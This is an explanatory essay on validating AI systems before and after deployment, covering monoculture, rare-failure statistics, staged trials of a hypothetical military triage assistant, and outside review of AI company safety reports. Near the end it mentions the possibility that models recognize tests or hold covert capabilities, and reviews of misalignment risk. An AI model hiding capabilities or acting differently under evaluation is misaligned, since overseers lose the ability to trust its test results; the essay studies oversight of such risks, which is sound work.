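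Sharing a system can do harm even when it is more accurate than what it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that when companies all use the same algorithm to evaluate job applicants, the average quality of hiring across the companies can fall, even though each decision may become more accurate. If they all overlook the same good applicant, nobody hires that person, whereas separate evaluations would give the applicant another chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that this happens only under certain conditions, but these hold in many standard models.

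Their result is about organizations choosing from the same pool, so it doesn't apply directly to summaries. But patients also benefit from a second look, since a nurse at a new hospital might notice an allergy the first one missed. If both hospitals use the same summarizer on the same record, the second summary will probably omit the allergy too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a shared model's errors as perfectly correlated across institutions, which seems too strong when the institutions have different records.

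Buying a different model for each site may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with shared components tend to make similar mistakes, and so do more accurate models. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research in which equally accurate models often gave conflicting predictions about the same person. When two summaries disagree, a nurse would at least know which record to check.

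Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how alike two models seem depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose two models each omit an allergy in 1 percent of records, and both omit it in 40 records out of 10,000. If their errors were independent, we would expect only one shared omission, so they seem to fail together 40 times as often as expected. But suppose all the omissions come from the 5 percent of records that contain scanned letters. Each model then fails on a fifth of those records, and chance alone would produce 20 shared omissions. The models now fail together only twice as often as expected, but both still miss the allergy in 40 records, which is the number that matters for patients.

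### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A hospital that checks 1,000 summaries and finds no omitted allergies can't conclude that the system never omits them, only that the true rate is probably at most about 3 in 1,000. This limit comes from a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If a failure hasn't occurred in n trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, reminding them that an adverse event they haven't seen can still happen.

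The rule comes from asking how bad a system could be and still have a reasonable chance of a clean test. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to .05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The hospital therefore needs about 30,000 summaries without an omission to support its claim of fewer than 1 omission in 10,000. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact number is 2,995, according to the documentation for an engineering software package called reliability.

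A system that meets the standard can still fail this test. If its true omission rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the rate the hospital allows, it has about a 26 percent chance of at least one omission in 30,000 summaries. A test that allows one omission needs about 47,000 summaries to support the same claim, and one that allows two needs about 63,000. The hospital should choose the size of the test beforehand, because extending it after each failure gives an unsafe system extra chances to pass.

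The rule also requires independent trials with a constant chance of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states. Suppose the 30,000 summaries come from 300 patients, with 100 summaries each. If the system either includes a patient's allergy in all 100 summaries or omits it from all 100, the hospital has only 300 independent trials. The limit is then 1 percent of patients instead of 1 in 10,000 summaries. If a patient's summaries are only partly alike, the limit falls between the two. Taking one summary from each of 30,000 patients would avoid most of this problem.

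The same applies to sites. If a system has worked well at 10 randomly chosen hospitals, up to 26 percent of all hospitals could still have some local feature that makes it fail, however many summaries each of the 10 checked. (With so few trials, 3/n is slightly too high, so this figure uses the exact formula.)

A clean result also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose 2 percent of the 30,000 records, or 600, mention the allergy only in a scanned letter. Even with no failures in those 600, the omission rate for such records could be as high as 1 in 200. At a hospital where 20 percent of records are like this, they alone could produce an omission in 1 of every 1,000 summaries, ten times the limit the test seemed to establish. If the vendor then updates the model, the results may not apply to the new version, because the trials tested the old one.

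### Accept, restrict, review or keep testing

Besides raising or lowering a cut-off, the Navy can grant waivers to recruits who miss it by a few points, add a course module or use additional screening tests, according to Held and colleagues. They note that an extra module can cost much less than a higher cut-off that disqualifies many recruits. A hospital has similar options.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Evidence needed |
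|---|---|---|
| Accept the system for all records | The worst plausible failure rate is tolerable | Enough clean trials on a representative sample, and the error rate of current practice |
| Restrict its use | Failures are concentrated in cases that staff or software can recognize | Separate results for the permitted cases, and proof that the excluded ones really stay out |
| Add human review | People can catch the errors in the time they have | The share of the system's own errors that reviewers catch under normal conditions |
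| Gather more evidence | A result could change the decision, and waiting is affordable | An estimate of what a wrong decision would cost and how much a trial would reduce that risk |

Current practice matters when setting a standard, because one that is too strict can do harm. If nurses' notes omit an allergy in 1 of every 1,000 handovers, a hospital that requires proof that the system does so in no more than 1 in 10,000 may keep the more dangerous method for years. About 3,000 trials without an omission would be enough to show that the system is better than the notes.

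Restricting the system to records without scanned letters would remove the 600 doubtful cases in the earlier example, but only if the software can recognize a scanned letter. If nurses have to spot unsuitable records themselves, they may miss some on the busiest nights.

Human review can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If the system omits an allergy in at most 1 in 1,000 summaries and reviewers catch at least 90 percent of omissions, at most 1 in 10,000 summaries will still omit an allergy after review. Establishing the first limit requires about 3,000 summaries with no omitted allergies. To establish the second, the hospital could plant about 30 omissions in practice summaries and check that reviewers catch them all. This is roughly a tenth of the testing needed to show that the system alone meets the 1 in 10,000 limit, but the combined conclusion is less certain because either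 of the two limits could be wrong.

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch the system's real omissions as often as the planted ones. They may catch fewer real ones, since an allergy in a barely legible letter is hard for both software and people to find. Reviewers who know that errors have been planted will also look harder than usual. The physicians who relied on a model's wrong answers about skin conditions are a warning that human review doesn't guarantee a 90 percent catch rate. A second language model used as the reviewer could make the same mistakes as the first, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that shared mistakes also affect models used as judges.

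Further testing is an investment. Roach's *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection* (1984) traces this idea to the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who showed in 1957 that a test's value depends on the decision it informs, the strategy for using the results, the value of each outcome and the cost of testing.

Suppose a summarizer has a 62 percent chance of being good. A hospital gains 1 unit from a good system and loses 3 from a bad one. Buying now has an expected value of .62 − 3 × .38, or −.52, so the hospital shouldn't buy. But if a trial could reliably show whether the summarizer is good, the hospital would buy it only if it was, and the expected gain before paying for the trial would be .62. A single hospital should pay no more than .62 units for the trial. For a chain of 100 hospitals making the same choice, the trial is worth up to 62 units. Real trials are worth less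 because they are less conclusive, but the chain can still afford a far better one than a single hospital could.

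## Validating in stages and after each change

Before committing to a full trial, an organization can run an inexpensive test that puts no patient at risk, then pay for a more demanding one only if the system passes. Most weak systems should fail before the organization has spent much money.

A hypothetical AI triage assistant for US military clinics can serve as an example. Each morning a medic decides which sick service members must see a doctor that day and which can wait for an ordinary appointment. The assistant reads the medic's notes and suggests an answer, but the medic decides. About 1 patient in 10 is urgent, and medics working alone wrongly tell 1 in 10 of those to wait, so they miss 10 urgent patients per 1,000 visits. The vendor claims that medics at these clinics will miss only 7 per 1,000 if they use this version of the assistant.

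### Developmental and operational testing

The US military already tests equipment in two broad phases. Developmental testing checks whether a system does what its designers intended, while they can still change it. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can do their jobs with it in realistic conditions. Doing both matters for military AI because technical measures "may not correlate directly to operational performance," as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned.

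The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the main rules for operational testing of AI. It requires testers to evaluate a model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. Testers check, for example, whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether users notice and react when it does something unexpected. The department's guidebooks explain how to meet the requirements in its manuals, according to CSIAC (2025), one of its information centers. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the developmental phase.

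The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, which leaves a large gap. The rules would not cover a triage assistant that uses a language model, although most of the procedures would make sense for it.

In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, urged the Air Force to keep testing each AI system throughout its life. Under the manual, operational testing does continue after a system enters service.

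### Five stages for the triage assistant

The clinics write down the rules for each stage before they see any results.

| Stage | Size | Advance if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark screening | 400 new written cases, 200 of them urgent | The assistant misses at most 11 urgent cases | It misses 12 or more |
| Realistic simulation | 40 medics with 30 acted cases each | Medics do at least as well with it as without it, and overrule at least 70 percent of planted bad advice | They do worse, or follow too much bad advice |
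| Silent running | 6,000 real visits | It misses clearly fewer urgent patients than medics do | It misses more, or does much worse at one clinic |
| Limited use with a comparison group | 36,700 real visits | Medics miss clearly fewer patients with it | Medics using it have missed 30 more patients by the halfway point |
| Wider use with monitoring | 2,000 visits checked each month | Checks find fewer than 24 missed patients | They find 24 or more |

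Some results will fall between the two rules. If silent running shows no clear difference, the clinics can collect more visits, because nobody is acting on the suggestions. If the trial with a comparison group shows no clear difference, the vendor has failed to support its claim.

### Screening and simulation

With 11 misses in 200 urgent cases, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the assistant's miss rate is just below 10 percent, the medics' own rate. But written cases are tidier than real ones, so passing only qualifies the assistant for a harder test. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. It similarly says that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, but recommends them when time, expertise or money is short.

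Official guidance explains how to run benchmarks in more detail than it explains what the scores mean for a job. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, left both interpreting results and testing AI agents out of its best-practice document.

Buyers often can't tell whether a difference between two scores is real. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel describes checking popular benchmarks against 46 good practices and finding that almost none distinguished signal from noise. NIST has since tried statistical models on results from 22 leading AI models and found that the statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

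The clinics should write the 400 cases themselves. The Department of Defense requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data, and testers keep the set from the developers. It has to represent real operations, include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. For the triage assistant, faulty inputs might include a mistyped temperature or notes with no pulse reading. NIST also launched a program in 2026 to test models on unseen data, though PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will start with models that handle images as well as text.

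For the simulation, 40 medics each see 30 actors who play patients, 15 with the assistant and 15 without. Actors cost more than language models playing patients, but in the chatbot trial simulated patients were much easier to help than real people. NIST's ARIA program also uses people. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the program combines testers' feedback with experts' annotations across varied real-world conditions.

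A simulation can include heat stroke and meningitis, which are too rare to wait for and too dangerous to experiment with. The Defense Department also uses simulation for rare and dangerous conditions, and requires evidence that the simulation accurately represents the real system and its environment.

In 3 of each medic's 15 assisted cases, the researchers make the assistant wrongly advise that an urgent patient can wait. Across all medics, that gives 120 chances to overrule bad advice. If medics overrule it 70 percent of the time, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same medic tend to be alike. The researchers leave these cases out when they compare medics' results with and without the assistant.

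### Silent running

During silent running, the assistant makes a suggestion at every real visit, but nobody at the clinic sees it, so it can't affect care. Four clinics with 60 visits a day each would provide 6,000 visits in five weeks. The assistant should receive only what was in the notes when the medic decided. If it also receives what a doctor wrote later, it may look accurate just by repeating the doctor. This problem may have affected the Epic sepsis model.

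Doctors then have to establish which patients really were urgent. Reading all 6,000 records would be expensive, but they can read every record in which someone raised an alarm and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, they would overlook every urgent patient whom both the medic and the assistant missed.

| Medic and assistant | Records | Records read | Urgent patients found | Estimated total |
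|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one marked the patient urgent | 1,500 | 1,500 | 580 | 580 |
| Both said the patient could wait | 4,500 | 900 | 4 | 20 |

Of the 580 urgent patients in the first row, the medics missed 40 and the assistant missed 20. Both missed an estimated 20 more, which brings the totals to 60 for the medics and 40 for the assistant, out of about 600. The assistant's miss rate is therefore 6.7 percent. Without the random sample, it would have appeared to be 3.4 percent.

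The figure of 20 comes from only four patients, and the true number could be from about 5 to 50. But that number adds equally to the medics' misses and the assistant's, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The assistant missed 20 fewer patients than the medics, with a standard error of about 8, so it can advance to the next stage.

### Limited use with a comparison group

Silent running can't show what medics will do with the suggestions. They might ignore the good ones, or stop thinking hard about patients the assistant marks as non-urgent. So eight clinics now use the assistant only on days that a computer picks at random for each clinic.

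The number of visits depends on how small a difference the clinics want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of missed patients without and with the assistant, the usual formula for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference is

visits per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of .010 and .007, this gives about 14,700 visits in each group. Visits on the same day at the same clinic are somewhat alike, so the researchers add 25 percent, for a total of about 36,700 visits across both groups. Eight clinics would need a little over 15 weeks to reach that total.

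Checking the results takes more work. About a week after each patient is told to wait, someone has to read that patient's record without knowing whether the assistant was on. If about 80 percent of patients are told to wait and each record takes two minutes, the reading will take nearly 1,000 hours.

A safety board checks for harm once, halfway through, because frequent checks would cause more false alarms. Someone who tests five times for a difference that doesn't exist, at the usual 5 percent level, has about a 14 percent chance of finding one at least once.

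If the assistant makes no difference, each group will have about 92 missed patients at the halfway point, and the difference between the groups will have a standard error of about 15. With a limit of 30 extra missed patients, the board would then have only about a 2 percent chance of stopping the trial. If the assistant raised the rate of missed patients from 10 to 15 per 1,000, the board would stop the trial about 83 percent of the time. The trial should pause immediately if a patient dies after the assistant wrongly advised waiting, whatever the totals.

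Comparisons of people with and without an AI system are starting to appear in official guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked in November for comments on a draft about uplift, which usually means how much more people can do with an AI system than without it.

### Wider use with monitoring

Now 40 clinics use the assistant, and doctors check a random 2,000 visits a month. If medics still miss 7 patients per 1,000 visits, the doctors will find about 14 missed patients in a typical month, and 24 or more in only about 1 month in 100. If the rate doubled, they would have about an 80 percent chance of finding at least 24 in the first month.

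These figures would hardly reveal a problem at a single clinic, which contributes only 50 of the visits and about one missed patient every three months. The clinics also need faster signals, such as patients returning within three days or a sudden change in how often medics overrule the assistant. The Defense Department expects testers to help detect changes in incoming data promptly and to support automatic alerts and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

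### Borrowing evidence from similar jobs

The clinics would save a lot of money if another hospital's study could replace some of these stages. Personnel psychologists have argued for decades about whether a test validated in one workplace needs to be validated again in another. Until the 1970s, most of them thought it did, because the same kind of test seemed to work in one factory and fail in another.

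In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that chance explained most of these differences. If a test has a validity of .25 everywhere and each study includes 70 workers, 95 percent of the observed correlations will fall between about .03 and .47, and nearly half won't be statistically significant. Schmidt and Hunter therefore combined many studies, subtracted the variation they would expect from chance, and allowed for differences in reliability and range restriction. Under this approach, called validity generalization, employers could rely on the test in similar jobs without a new study if little variation remained.

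The JPM Project's results support part of the argument, since AFQT scores correlated positively with hands-on performance in all 23 jobs. But the correlations varied more than chance would suggest. If the true correlation were .26 in every job, with about 300 people in each, only about one of the 23 correlations should fall outside .15 to .37, whereas at least four did. Differences in range restriction and reliability may explain some of this variation, but the contrast between riflemen's navigation and grenade scores suggests that the correlation also depends on the work itself.

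Critics also pointed out that the method can overlook real differences when studies are small. Schmidt and Hunter's rule of thumb was that if chance and similar distortions explained at least 75 percent of the variation in results, the rest was probably a distortion too. If a test's true validity varied between workplaces, mostly from .13 to .37, and each study had 70 workers, chance would still account for about 78 percent of the variation. An analyst using the rule would conclude that the test works equally well everywhere, although it is almost three times as valid in some workplaces as in others.

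Another objection is that the corrections depend on assumptions, as the dispute over range restriction showed. Validity may also change over time. In 1989 a National Research Council committee accepted that the government's General Aptitude Test Battery had some validity across many jobs but found lower correlations in newer studies than in older ones.

Even supporters need a way to decide which jobs are similar. US government guidelines from 1978 allow an employer to borrow a validity study if job analysis shows that people in both jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviors. Two clinics where medics triage young soldiers from short notes might meet that standard, but a clinic and a hospital emergency room probably wouldn't.

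Validity generalization is harder to apply to AI systems. Schmidt and Hunter had hundreds of studies to combine, whereas a clinic may find only one study of an older model. Their argument also concerned correlations, which don't measure the level of performance. For the triage assistant, the miss rate, as well as the correlation, has to hold at the new clinic.

### When a change needs a new study

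After a change, the clinics should go back to the earliest stage whose result the change could alter. They don't always have to repeat the whole procedure.

| Change | What could go wrong | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It makes mistakes the old one didn't | Stored cases, silent running and, if its advice differs much, a new comparison |
| Reworded prompt | A few answers change unexpectedly | Stored cases, with doctors reading every changed answer |
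| Less experienced medics | They follow more bad advice | Simulation, then a closely watched start |
| New clinic | Patients, notes or software differ | Silent running at that clinic |
| Same clinic, but training moves to a hotter climate | Heat illness becomes common | Extra checks of heat cases |

The records from silent running make a new version much easier to test. Doctors identified 584 urgent patients in them, and the old version missed 24. Suppose a new version catches 12 of those 24 but misses 7 patients whom the old one caught. It misses 19 instead of 24, which is too small a difference to show that it is better. The 7 new misses deserve more attention than the total, because medics have learned where the old version goes wrong and may not be on guard against new kinds of mistake. The clinics should also keep adding recent cases to the test set. The Department of Defense likewise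 lists expanding the independent test set over time as an optional part of testing a model.

The Navy reviews its ASVAB standards routinely because the need for a new study isn't always apparent, according to Held and colleagues. It watches for warning signs such as high failure rates in training, a major change to the curriculum, shorter courses and new or merged jobs. The other services mostly run new studies when a need arises. For AI systems, the Department of Defense requires program managers to specify in advance what will trigger new operational tests after a system enters service.

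AI developers have begun to set rules for when to update their safety reports. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

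Medical regulators face the same problem when a company wants to improve software they have already approved. In guidance finalized in December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how a company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test each one, and their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

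This kind of plan works best for changes that a company can describe in advance, such as retraining software on images from a new scanner. A plan for replacing one general-purpose language model with another would be much harder to write, because the vendor can't list everything that will be different.

### Who runs the study and who can publish it

The vendor wants the assistant to pass, and the office that chose it may too, so neither should mark the records or decide whether the trial has met a stopping rule. In the military, a separate test agency runs operational tests. The Defense Department also wants purchase contracts to give its testers access to developers' models, training data and safety documents. A vendor has less reason to agree to this after the sale.

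Recent reviews of an AI company's safety claims show how much the terms of a review matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that the models recognize tests more often than the company believes. METR reviewed two parts of the report on different terms.

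| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any of it | No redactions, minor wording changes |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

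In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Anthropic could have blocked the review but didn't. Still, readers can't tell from published reviews whether a company has blocked others.

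For the November work, METR had much more access, but readers could see less of the evidence because, Anthropic said, some of the information could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists, as far as the redactions allow, which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, although they can't check the reasoning.

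METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is a weak stopping rule if informed reviewers can't tell whether a model has crossed it. The clinics' limit of 30 extra missed patients is crude, but the safety board can tell by counting whether it has been reached.

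Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to social ties between METR's staff and AI companies and to a shared research center that hosts employees of some AI labs. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and required evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in Anthropic. The equity rule doesn't address social ties or Anthropic's power to end the arrangement.

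METR has criticized Anthropic in public, although Gyges is right that it can't make the company stop. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about an earlier report from February 2026, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Auditors need structured claims and agreed ways to test them, and neither exists yet for the risk of losing control of AI. The triage assistant is easier to audit because two doctors can usually agree on whether a patient was urgent.

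In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described different protections for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called full safety cases an aspiration because AI models are harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants.

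A high-stakes claim needs both internal and outside review. Internal reviewers can see everything and act within hours, but they work for the company that wants to release the model. Outside reviewers can disagree more freely, although they depend on the company for evidence. The clinics can avoid some of METR's difficulties by settling the terms before the trial starts. The vendor could correct factual errors and ask the clinics to remove security details, but it couldn't block publication, and the clinics would publish the results whether or not they favored the assistant.

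### Models that change faster than studies finish

The first four stages would take about seven months, including time to read records and make decisions. By then the vendor will probably have a newer model, and will say the results are out of date. The field trials described earlier took even longer.

The clinics can reply that they need an assistant that is good enough, and the newest one may not be. They could require the vendor to keep the tested version available and unchanged for two years. This arrangement fails if the vendor goes out of business or has to fix a security flaw, so the clinics also need a quick way to test small changes.

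Later versions take less time to validate, because the clinics already have test cases, trained reviewers and software for silent running. A new version can run silently while medics still use the old one. Some findings also still apply when the model changes, such as how many patients medics miss on their own and what they tend to leave out of their notes.

A larger trial would be faster too. The comparison takes 15 weeks because only eight clinics take part. With 40 clinics, the same 36,700 visits would take about three weeks, plus time for follow-up and reading. Each new version could then go through its own randomized comparison before replacing the old one.

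Delaying the rollout until after the trial could harm patients. If the vendor is right, the assistant would prevent 3 missed patients per 1,000 visits, or about 7 a day across 40 clinics. But if it actually added 5 per 1,000, using it everywhere would harm or endanger 12 more patients a day, and nobody knows before the trial which is closer to the truth. The possible harm from waiting is a good reason to include more clinics in the trial, but not to skip it.

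The objection is stronger when a developer is already using the frontier model under review to build the next one. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's July models 14 and 16 weeks after the date the report covered. No outside reviewer can keep up if development continues regardless of the review. The alternative is to hold off further development until the evidence is in. OpenAI proposed something close to this in September, when it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.
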